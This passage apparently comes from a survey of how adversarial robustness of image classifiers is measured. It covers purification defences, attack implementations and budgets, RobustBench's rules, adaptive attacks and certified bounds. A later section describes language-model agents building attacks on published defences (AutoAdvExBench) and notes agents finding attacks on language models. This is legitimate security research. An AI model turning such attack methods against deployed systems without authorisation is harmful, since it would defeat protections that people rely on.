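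Other attacks are sometimes stronger than AutoAttack against these defences. Using the same kind of gradient for both attacks, Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's accuracy at 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with averaging. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also notes that AutoAttack's version for random models was sometimes weaker than its standard version. One likely reason is that Auto-PGD compares losses to determine when to shorten its steps and where to restart, and those losses now contain noise. Kassis and colleagues obtained 48.05% with AutoAttack and 128 draws, which suggests that more averaging can largely fix this problem.

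Most of the robustness that DiffPure seemed to gain from random denoising steps was probably due to a failure of the attack used to measure it. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy fell 31 points, from 70.64% to 39.86%, when they made these steps deterministic. Under the stronger attack in *ADBM*, accuracy was 45.83% with random steps and 41.21% with a deterministic sampler, a gap of less than five points.

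Kassis and colleagues also designed a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. It limits LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, instead of the largest change to any pixel. Against DiffPure with a majority vote over 128 purifications, it left 2.73% accuracy on one CIFAR-10 classifier and 3.13% on another. The defence therefore fails against this kind of change, but because the threat model is different, these figures are not estimates of its robust accuracy at 8/255.

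### Defences that optimise at test time

Other defences optimise each input before classifying it. Wu and colleagues' Hedge Defense, for example, takes 20 gradient steps that raise the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all the classes, staying within 8/255 of the image it receives. Raising this sum pushes the prediction away from equal probabilities for every class. The method depends on adversarial training making the loss flatter for the correct class than for the wrong ones, so that the steps weaken a wrong prediction more than a correct one.

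On a leading adversarially trained network, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. But Wu and colleagues built the adversarial images on the network without the defence and applied the defence afterwards. The result shows that the defence's optimisation can repair images from an attacker who doesn't know about it. An adaptive attacker would look for images that still fool the network after the optimisation's 20 steps, which means computing gradients through a process that itself uses gradients.

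Two defences that Lee and Kim tested show how much approximate gradients can change an estimate of robustness. DISCO, which reconstructs each image with a separate network, had 47.18% accuracy under BPDA and 0% under an attack with direct gradients. SODEF, which adds a system of differential equations to a classifier, seemed to improve accuracy under AutoAttack from the undefended classifier's 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients. With full gradients, SODEF's accuracy was 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

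*TARO* (2026) combines both approaches by using a diffusion model to optimise each image at test time. It reports 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the low-frequency attack, while a version of DiffPure has 0%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the history of MimicDiffusion is a reason for caution about figures above 90%. If an attack misses any step from the input through the optimisation to the label, its failure is weak evidence of robustness. *TARO* also describes a transfer test using images built against the DiffPure version. Such a test can expose a masked gradient if the images fool *TARO*, but an attacker who targeted *TARO* directly might find different images.

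*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purification by image compression, warns against treating the difficulty of computing gradients as robustness. A slow defence can also be mistaken for a robust one. If a defence takes 100 network passes per image, each attack step takes about 100 times as long, so an evaluator with a fixed amount of computing time will run fewer steps or average fewer draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes averaging as the standard test for random gradients, but the number of draws still has to be large enough for the defence being tested.

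### Whether randomness raises a real attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that an attacker who can only query the model has no gradients to average. Noise that makes a black-box attack need far more queries may protect a web service even when a white-box attack breaks the model. RSE's results under NES and SPSA support this, and Dong and colleagues found that two randomised ImageNet defences also did better than the other models under most query-based attacks.

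Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that randomness can instead make a deployed model less secure than its deterministic version. If an image fools the model on 5% of runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A deterministic model that labelled the image correctly once would do so every time. They also argue that removing randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate without weakening one that is truly robust.

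Repeated attempts help an attacker more against some services than others. Kassis and colleagues note that a login system might block someone after about ten failures, while a person sending spam or phishing messages can keep trying. Majority voting reduces this risk. With 11 votes, an image that fools 5% of runs would win a majority only about six times in a million. But voting also makes the model's answers steadier, which should make a query attack's comparisons more reliable. A defender therefore can't assume that voting preserves all the protection noise gave against black-box search.

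The existing black-box results don't show how large that protection is, because Dong and colleagues adapted their white-box attacks to randomness but used the same black-box settings for every defence. A fairer test would let the black-box attacker repeat queries and average the scores, with every repetition counted towards the query budget. The evaluator would run the attack on the randomised model and on a deterministic version of it, then plot the share of images fooled against the total number of queries.

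The defenders' claim would be supported if even the best averaging attack needed many times more queries to reach the same success rate against the random model. The count should include resubmissions of the final image, and the evaluator should resubmit unaltered images equally often to measure how many mistakes the noise causes without an attacker. The evaluator would then report how many more queries a stated type of attacker needs, such as ten times as many to fool the model on half the images, alongside the white-box estimate.

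## How budgets, code and settings change the estimate

Two evaluators can run the same attack on the same deterministic model and get different estimates. For example, both may report accuracy under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, but have used different code, losses, numbers of restarts and test images. These choices can affect the estimate more than the choice between two good attacks.

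### Scoring attacks against the best known result

To measure such effects, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' inventors. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models, mostly with the default settings. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

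Cinà and colleagues enforced the cap without editing anyone's code by wrapping each model in a program that counted the passes. Once an attack reached the limit, the program returned only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack kept running but made no more progress. The program also saved the best adversarial example found along the way, whatever the attack returned. Fixed-budget attacks split their passes among ten perturbation budgets. In the ℓ∞ norm, the search started at 1/255, doubled the budget after a failure or halved it after a success, and then narrowed the range by binary search.

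The benchmark's score, called optimality, compares the changes an attack found with the smallest ones that any of the attacks found. Plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, and let A be the area under the curve for one attack. Let A* be the area for all the attacks combined image by image, C the clean accuracy, and ε₀ the budget at which the combined accuracy reaches zero. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. Then

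optimality = (C · ε₀ − A) / (C · ε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known change on every image and 0% if it finds nothing within ε₀. Cinà and colleagues average the score over models.

Suppose a model labels four images correctly and two attacks find the changes below. The area under each curve is then the average change, with any change above ε₀ counted as ε₀.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
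|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Image 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Image 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Image 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0275 | 0.025 |
| Optimality | 67% | 83% | 100% |

For attack A, the score is (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.04 − 0.025), or 67%. Both attacks leave accuracy at 25% at a budget of 0.04, so a test at that budget alone would have shown no difference between them.

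An optimality score can't be converted into points of robust accuracy, and one hard image can change it a lot. If image 4 needed a change of 0.4 under attack A and 0.8 under attack B, ε₀ would rise to 0.4 and the scores to 96% and 99%, although the attacks performed exactly as before on the other three images. An attack can therefore score high and still have a large error at the budget an evaluator cares about. The score also doesn't measure how far the best known changes are from the true minimum.

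### One algorithm, several implementations

Auto-PGD's score depended heavily on which implementation Cinà and colleagues ran. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm, the original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version about 26%. By default, ART's version starts from five random points instead of one. The extra restarts, which usually make an attack stronger, used up the allowed passes on the first few budgets, so the search ended before it reached smaller ones. If one run takes 200 passes, five take 1,000, and a cap of 2,000 passes covers two budgets instead of ten.

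Restarts may not explain the whole gap. ART's version averaged 1,176 passes per image, so on many images it can't have reached the cap. The gap was also much smaller in the ℓ∞ norm, where ART's version scored 77.5% and the original 97.5%. Despite its low score, ART's version might still give a good estimate at a single budget with no cap, because the five restarts would then probably help.

On ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% and the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss. They don't report running either version with the other's loss, so the cause isn't certain. The two versions scored about equally on CIFAR-10, which suggests any effect of the loss depends on the models.

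Some implementations also do more work per step. In the ℓ2 norm, Foolbox's DeepFool made about 255 backward passes per image and ART's made 1,341, yet ART's scored lower, at 32.3% against 40.6%. The original code for the BB attack crashes unless every image in the batch already fools the model after the first stage. Foolbox's version runs, but in the ℓ∞ norm it fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 42.9% of images even with no limit on the size of the change, so the problem must lie in the attack or its settings.

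*Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises auditing an attack's code before relying on it. An evaluator using Auto-PGD would need to check at least the loss and the number of restarts, because the attack's name doesn't specify either.

### Steps, restarts and target classes

If the number of passes is not capped, an extra restart or target class can lower the robustness estimate but cannot raise it, as long as the evaluator keeps every earlier success. With a cap, each extra run leaves fewer steps for the others. For example, at two passes per step, a limit of 2,000 passes allows one run of 1,000 steps, five runs of 200, or nine targeted runs of about 111.

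The cap changes the comparison between targeted and untargeted attacks. Targeted Auto-PGD was clearly stronger in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, which gave it more runs per image. In Cinà and colleagues' capped CIFAR-10 tests, the two versions scored almost the same in the ℓ∞ norm (97.6% targeted, 97.5% untargeted), and the targeted version scored lower in the ℓ1 norm (85.4% against 90.9%). These scores are averages over five models, so they don't rule out a large advantage on a particular defence.

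The number of attack steps can also change which model looks better, as Dong and colleagues found, and so can the step size. When Croce and Hein tested plain PGD, the network from Mustafa and colleagues kept more accuracy than the one from Chan and colleagues with steps of ε/10, but less with steps of 2ε. Both networks were almost defenceless against AutoAttack.

### Test images and random seeds

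*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* shortened AutoAttack and also used only a fixed random quarter of each CIFAR test set, or 2,500 images. Its accuracies are half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's, which the paper attributes to borderline images that survive the shorter attack. But when accuracy is 70%, the accuracy on a random quarter of 10,000 images typically differs from the accuracy on the full set by about 0.8 points. The choice of images could therefore explain the entire difference, or it could hide a larger effect of the shorter attack.

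For a model with robust accuracy R, the standard error from testing n randomly chosen images is

√[ R(1 − R) / n ]

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images, 1.0 for 2,500 and 1.6 for the 1,024 images in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. Errors of this size are harmless when a study finds that accuracy falls to zero, but they matter a great deal when two defences are one point apart.

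Testing both models on the same images helps more when the models disagree on fewer of them. For one CIFAR-100 network, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that its new classifier raised accuracy from 42.7% to 43.1%, a net gain of 10 images out of 2,500. That gain is unlikely to be due to chance if 10 images became robust and none stopped being robust, but it is only about one standard error if 60 became robust and 50 stopped.

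Model rankings can change when models are tested on a subset of images, even a large one. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) compared AutoAttack rankings of ImageNet models on 10,000 random images with the ranking on all 50,000. Over 100 trials, the ranking coefficient averaged 0.907, with a spread of 0.026. If the ranking covered the five ImageNet models tested elsewhere in the paper, swapping two adjacent models would give a rank correlation of 0.9.

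Random seeds affect an attack's starting points and any random proposals. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) repeated a query attack with three seeds on eleven models. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 1.2 points for any one model and 0.3 points for the average over models. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a one-point difference between two models in a single run of this attack would be weak evidence that one is harder to fool.

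Runs of an attack with different seeds can agree closely and still overestimate robust accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images have adversarial examples that the attack finds from half of its random starting points. Each run misses about 50 of them and so overestimates robust accuracy by about half a point, but the total typically varies by only five images, or 0.05 points, from seed to seed. Averaging over seeds would leave that error in place. Counting an image as fooled if any of five runs succeeds would remove most of it, because all five would miss only about three images.

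The training seed raises a separate problem, because each training run produces a different network with its own robust accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained networks that differed only in their seed and counted how many of 100 robustness properties a verifier could prove for each. The standard deviation between seeds was larger than the improvements that many papers on certified robustness report.

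The study then split the properties into two halves to check whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation between halves was strong for MNIST but weak for a set of Mars frost images, so some apparently better networks may just have suited the test images. These results concern proofs, and part of the variation may come from how easily the verifier handles each network. Still, a new defence tested on one trained network needs a larger lead than the attack's own variation would suggest.

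### How the perturbation budget reorders models

The ranking of two models can reverse as the budget grows, even if the attack succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists within the budget. Suppose every image needs a change of just over 0.04 to fool model A, while for model B half the images need 0.02 and half need 0.10. At a budget of 0.03, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 50%. At 0.05, A has 0% and B still has 50%.

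The two strongest CIFAR-10 models that Dong and colleagues tested change rank twice as the perturbation budget grows. The PGD-trained model leads on unaltered images, TRADES leads under white-box attack at 8/255 and 0.05 (about 13/255), and the PGD-trained model leads again at 0.15 (about 38/255).

Both models were trained for a budget of 8/255, so the second swap matters little to someone concerned only with changes of that size. The attack could also cause part of the swap, if it misses more adversarial examples on TRADES as the budget grows. Even so, anyone claiming that one of the two models is more robust needs to state the budget.

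Under transfer attacks, two defences swap rank much closer to the standard budget. At 8/255, the ensemble defence ADP was about a percentage point more accurate than the PGD-trained model under the transferred iterative attack. But the median change needed to fool ADP was 0.048, compared with 0.055 for the PGD-trained model. At a budget of 0.048 (about 12/255), ADP's accuracy is therefore about 50% and the PGD-trained model's is higher, so the order reverses somewhere between 8/255 and about 12/255.

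Changing the norm can change the estimate even more than changing the budget. Talluri reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms for ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks them by ℓ∞ accuracy.

### Whether the best attack stays the best

An evaluator who can run only a few attacks can use earlier tests to choose them only if the ranking of attacks carries over to the new model, data and norm. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tested whether it does by taking well-known white-box attacks apart and recombining the pieces. They combined four losses, four optimisers, three ways of weighting the gradients, three norms and two optional steps to produce 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

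They ran the attacks on seven datasets, on both undefended and adversarially trained networks. For each setting, they plotted the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget, and ranked every attack by the area between its curve and this lower limit. The method resembles the optimality score, but it takes the limit from the best attack at each budget rather than the best result for each image. In some comparisons, they also took each attack's computing time into account.

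Rankings carried over fairly well within a norm but not between norms, with the worst agreement between ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts how many values change. For example, a random start immediately uses up most of the budget in the ℓ0 norm but doesn't have this drawback in the ℓ∞ norm, where every pixel may change anyway. Cinà and colleagues similarly found that PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, had the best CIFAR-10 score in the ℓ1 norm (93.2%) but scored only 39.3% in the ℓ0 norm.

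Sheatsley and colleagues found that how well rankings carried over between datasets depended on the norm. The ℓ0 rankings were similar on most datasets, and the ℓ2 rankings were moderately similar. In the ℓ∞ norm, rankings transferred almost perfectly from MNIST to a set of small clothing images, and from one network-intrusion dataset to another, but less well between images and other data. CIFAR-10's rankings didn't match those of any other dataset under any norm, which they attribute to its 3,072 input values, about four times as many as the next largest dataset has.

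The AttackBench results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are more encouraging. In each of the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the same attack came first on both datasets, with targeted Auto-PGD leading in ℓ∞. The order below first place was less stable, and FMN came third on ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm but wasn't among the top five on CIFAR-10. However, both datasets consist of colour photographs, and Cinà and colleagues compared attacks that researchers had already designed and tuned, whereas most of the 576 attacks were mechanical combinations.

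Adversarial training can overturn a ranking of attacks. On MNIST in the ℓ2 norm, the ten best attacks on the undefended network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one, worse than the median of about 288 expected from ten attacks picked at random.

Sheatsley and colleagues traced such reversals to a minority of the components. They made 1,690 comparisons, such as one loss against another on a given dataset, and measured how often the first component gave the stronger attack. Adversarial training changed that share by ten percentage points or more in only 334 of them. The largest change was on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy beat the DLR loss in 96% of pairings on the adversarially trained network, 45 points more than on the undefended one. The researchers suggest an attack does well when its loss matches the one used in training.

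Croce and Hein found the opposite on their 43 defended models, where DLR was on average the stronger loss for Auto-PGD. The two results are compatible because Croce and Hein's collection included defences that make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, while Sheatsley and colleagues used only ordinary PGD training and scored attacks over the whole range of budgets. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar defence can't know which case applies, so running both losses is safer than using only the one that did better in an earlier benchmark.

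## Worst-case ensembles, adaptive attacks and verified bounds

No attack is the strongest on every model, so careful evaluators run several and count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Such a set of attacks is a worst-case ensemble. Adding an attack to it can lower the estimate of robust accuracy but never raise it. The leaderboard RobustBench tests every model with one fixed ensemble, AutoAttack, and also records any lower figure that someone obtains with another attack. For every model, the figures must then fall in this order:

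certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ best known value ≤ AutoAttack estimate

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which someone has proved that the model's prediction stays correct under every allowed change. It is zero if nobody has proved anything about the model. AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy by at most the gap between its estimate and certified accuracy.

### Which models RobustBench accepts

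Croce and colleagues chose AutoAttack as the standard test because it combines white-box and black-box attacks, needs no tuning, and had given lower accuracy than the original papers reported for almost every model. Its four attacks run one after another, each only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. The maintainers run the test themselves instead of copying figures from papers. Developers can have a model listed temporarily without sharing the trained network, but the entry is marked as unverified.

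*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. Croce and colleagues said they would replace it if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beat it on many models with similar compute.

A fixed test invites defences that happen to defeat that test without making the model more robust. RobustBench therefore accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

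- Their gradients are generally not zero, because Croce and colleagues consider attacks that work without gradients weaker.
- They give the same output every time for the same input.
- They don't run an optimisation loop while classifying an image.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the limits could bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded models. In May 2026, RobustBench's package description still listed all three limits, so readers can't use the leaderboard to compare a randomised purifier with an adversarially trained network.

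### The Square Attack warning

For some models that meet all three conditions, the white-box attacks still overestimate robustness. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning when Square Attack, the black-box attack that runs last, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. On 10,000 test images, that means Square Attack succeeded on more than 20 images where all the white-box attacks had failed.

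This check is more sensitive than comparing accuracy under a white-box attack with accuracy under a black-box attack. Square Attack can be far weaker overall and still trigger the warning, as long as it succeeds on enough images that the other attacks missed. False alarms should be rare on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the 15 such networks from Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, Square Attack and two other attacks together succeeded on at most 24 images that the targeted version of Auto-PGD had missed.

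Croce and colleagues added the warning because Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network by more than ten points after the white-box attacks had finished. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one then lowered the estimate from 18.50% to 7.40%. With the warning, an evaluator would have known that 18.50% was too high, but not by how much.

The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because Square Attack can reveal a problem only on images where its own attack succeeds. The warning status is also missing for many older models. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of 2 April 2026, RobustBench lists it as "Unknown" for 32 of 99 entries. These include networks from Zhang and Xu, Kim and Wang, and Wang and Zhang. AutoAttack's four components had disagreed by more than 25 points on each of these networks.

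### Small and large corrections

RobustBench shows the AutoAttack estimate and the best known value in separate columns and ranks models by the best known value. The April 2026 leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 lists 98 defended models and one undefended model. The top model is a large network adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the leaderboard lists no lower robust accuracy for it. The newest defences on the leaderboard date from 2024, so it provides little information about later work.

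For 82 of the 98 defended models, the two columns are identical. Another 12 have corrections of less than 0.4 points. One of these fell from 64.64% to 64.58%, or six images, and the mixed classifier MixedNUTS fell from 70.08% to 69.71%, or 37 images. The other four models have corrections ranging from 2.2 to 11.1 points.

The many small corrections are only narrow evidence that AutoAttack is very accurate on ordinary models. Identical columns may only mean that nobody submitted a stronger attack. Eleven of the 12 small corrections come from three papers whose evaluations added the same attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack. If MultiTargeted misses the same images as AutoAttack, the true error could be larger than the corrections suggest.

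Two other results support the view that the error is usually small. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard of 3 April 2026, a newer attack, MALT, is credited with lowering two models' accuracy by only 0.01 and 0.06 points. In a contest to break the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the three best attacks on the leaderboard were within 0.07 points of one another. Croce and colleagues caution that attacks may have overfitted to this network because so many researchers test on it.

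Three of the four large corrections on CIFAR-10, and one more on CIFAR-100, affect networks made by adding a component to a network already on the leaderboard. MeanSparse adds an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. SODEF is the defence based on differential equations that Lee and Kim also tested. The figures are percentages.

| Added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
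|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to improve robustness by between 1.0 and 4.7 points. In every case, a later attack reduced the modified network's robustness below the original's. A ranking by AutoAttack alone would put the first MeanSparse network at the top instead of second, and SODEF fifth instead of 16th.

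SODEF's correction came partly from adversarial images built against the original network and transferred to the modified one, which suggests that SODEF had masked the gradients. The MeanSparse corrections came from versions of Auto-PGD adapted to the MeanSparse operator.

These corrections don't prove that the components made the networks less robust. The original networks may not have been attacked as thoroughly, so their true robust accuracy could also be lower than the leaderboard shows. In general, values in the best known column are closer to the truth than AutoAttack's but harder to compare, because some models have been tested far more than others.

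### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. The RobustBench website describes such attacks as very useful but time-consuming, impossible to standardise by definition, and complementary to AutoAttack. Croce and Hein likewise proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break thirteen published defences. Several of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, so they had often failed to find the right one. Tramèr and colleagues also noted that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several models whose accuracy was close to zero under adaptive attacks, but they didn't analyse why.

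Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, examined one such failure. They placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the denoiser on attacked images, with a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the training data. Nothing about the combined model suggests that it would block gradients, since every part is differentiable and the denoiser has a shortcut connection of a kind that usually helps gradients flow.

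PGD with 50 steps and five starts lowered accuracy by only a few points, while an adaptive attack succeeded on nearly every image. The same training method produced this gap on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with several types of classifier.

Square Attack was partly effective against a single model of this kind, so AutoAttack's warning might have exposed it. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models and picked one at random for each prediction or gradient, which defeated black-box attacks as well. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the CIFAR-10 ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under the adaptive attack. The 99% margins of error are 2.5 and 3.6 points, too small to explain the gap. Taken at face value, the 90.8% would place the ensemble 17 points above the best model on the April 2026 leaderboard.

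RobustBench would reject this ensemble because its output is random, but people also use AutoAttack outside RobustBench. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness and suggests its version for random models. Boytsov and colleagues say the warning is easy to miss and the suggested version contains only gradient attacks, which this kind of masking can defeat. They add that a model can become random by accident if someone tests it while it is still in training mode and some of its units switch off at random.

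Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, report a failure that can occur without randomness. The defences they tested add a dummy class for every real class, so a classifier for ten classes has twenty outputs. Training steers attacked images of a cat, for example, towards "dummy cat", which the classifier then reports as "cat".

AutoAttack perturbs the input to raise any other output above that of the correct class. Against this defence, the easiest output to raise is often the correct class's dummy partner, which leaves the final label correct. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, one leading defence had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack that accounted for the dummy classes. A network that combined PGD training with dummy classes had 56.80% accuracy under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer version of the new attack. That version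 used 1,000 steps, while Yu and colleagues count 4,900 for AutoAttack, so a lack of computation does not explain AutoAttack's weaker result.

As described, such a classifier breaks none of RobustBench's three rules. The Square Attack warning might not appear either, because the usual form of Square Attack also tries to raise any other output above that of the correct class. An evaluator would have to notice how the defence turns its twenty outputs into ten labels.

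### Whether AI systems can build adaptive attacks

Independent adaptive evaluations are too rare for a leaderboard to rely on them alone. If AI systems could produce them, every new defence could get one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could build working attacks on published image defences.

Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of these papers, mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Most of the 211 defences are therefore hard for people or machines to check. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 defences from a Google training course that rewrites published methods in short, clear code.

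For each defence, the language model receives the code, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy below half of clean accuracy. A program can check every image, so the result doesn't depend on human judgement.

By this standard, even a perfect attack would fail on some defences. The network from Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is slightly more than half of its clean accuracy. A score of 100% may therefore be impossible if the collection includes defences that are really robust.

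General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialised agent that works in four stages: running the defended model, making it differentiable, trying a single gradient step and then repeated steps. The table combines their results with those in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* and shows the share of defences that each system broke.

| System | Published code | Training exercises |
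|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Performance on the exercises was a poor predictor of performance on published code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many published defences.

Many of the failures had nothing to do with robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published implementations into a form it could attack and made 22 of them differentiable, so it failed on 29 defences before it had a usable gradient. It carried out a successful single-step attack on 13 and a repeated-step attack on 11. None of the models tested in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

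A failed attack by one of these agents is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works. A successful attack is strong evidence against the code it targeted, but Carlini and colleagues warn that some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned versions of the published method. Some of the defences had been broken in earlier papers, which could have been in a language model's training data. This probably didn't raise the scores much, since giving the models the relevant attack paper made little difference.

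Language models have improved a great deal since these 2025 results, so 37% should not be read as a current limit. In a different setting, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents discovered attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

### Exact verification and certified bounds

Even a very good adaptive attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof that no allowed change to an image alters its label. A small example shows the two main ways of finding one. Suppose an attacker may set a single pixel value x anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the correct class leads the only other class by

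m = 0.05 + b − a, where a = max(0, x − 0.5) and b = max(0, x − 0.4)

Here a and b are two ReLU units. The image is robust if m stays positive over the whole range.

An exact verifier checks each possible combination of unit states separately. When x is between 0.4 and 0.5, unit a is off and m = x − 0.35, which has a minimum of 0.05 at x = 0.4. When x is between 0.5 and 0.6, both units are on and m is always 0.15. The lead never falls below 0.05, so the image is robust. This example has only two cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units.

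A certified bound avoids this work by giving each unit a range of values. In the example, a lies between 0 and 0.1 and b between 0 and 0.2, so m is at least 0.05 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.05. The bound is negative, so the method can't prove that the image is robust, although it is. The calculation combines the lowest value of b with the highest value of a, which occur at different inputs, x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. More precise methods track some of these connections between units but need more computation.

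Attacks and certified bounds together divide the test images into three groups: images the model gets wrong, either unmodified or under attack; images on which it is proven robust; and undecided images. The undecided share is the AutoAttack estimate of robust accuracy minus the certified accuracy. Two networks from Zhang and colleagues, trained to make their robustness easy to prove, have very few undecided images.

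| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, budget 0.3 | 98.38 | 93.96 | 93.32 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 44.73 | 32.64 | 32.24 | 0.40 |

AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of 10,000 images on the MNIST network and at most 40 on the CIFAR-10 network, a guarantee that comparing attacks with each other could not give.

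The ensemble's error on MNIST is small, but its individual attacks can have larger errors. Croce and Hein measured 96.84% accuracy under FAB alone on the same network, so FAB failed on at least 288 images where another attack succeeded. A small error at one budget also doesn't guarantee a small error at another. In the exact tests by Tjeng and colleagues, PGD's error was far larger at the largest budget than at the smallest.

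### Why proofs don't yet settle large models

The networks at the top of the leaderboard are too large for exact methods, and certified bounds are often far too low for networks not trained for provable robustness. Croce and colleagues therefore leave lower bounds out of RobustBench's standard evaluation, although they accept verified models. The certified CIFAR-10 network in the table above is one of these models and ranks 92nd.

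Training a network to be easy to verify solves the problem of loose bounds but can greatly reduce accuracy. The certified CIFAR-10 network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half as many as the top model. The drop was much smaller on MNIST, where the certified network also had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack of the nine that Croce and Hein tested.

AutoAttack was accurate on the certified networks, but it may be less accurate on the leading ones. Training for certification keeps the range of each unit's possible values narrow, which may also make a network easier to attack reliably. The dummy-class defences and the denoising front end made networks harder to attack reliably, and AutoAttack overestimated their robustness by 29 points or more.

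Verifying a random sample of images could limit how many adversarial examples the attacks might have missed, without requiring a proof for every image. Suppose a verifier fully checked 200 randomly chosen images that had withstood every attack, and found no adversarial examples. We could then be 95% confident that the attacks had missed adversarial examples for fewer than 1.5% of the surviving images. The verifier would have to finish on all 200, because if it ran out of time on the hardest images, those could be the ones with adversarial examples that the attacks had missed.

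The top CIFAR-10 model currently has an upper bound of 73.71% on its robust accuracy and no published lower bound on the leaderboard. Its robust accuracy would be below the certified network's only if the attacks had missed adversarial examples on more than 41% of all test images. Errors that large have occurred on defences that mask gradients, but none is known for ordinary adversarial training tested with AutoAttack. The top model is therefore very probably more robust than the certified one, although this is inferred from the record of past attacks and has not been proven.

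## Attack success rates on language models

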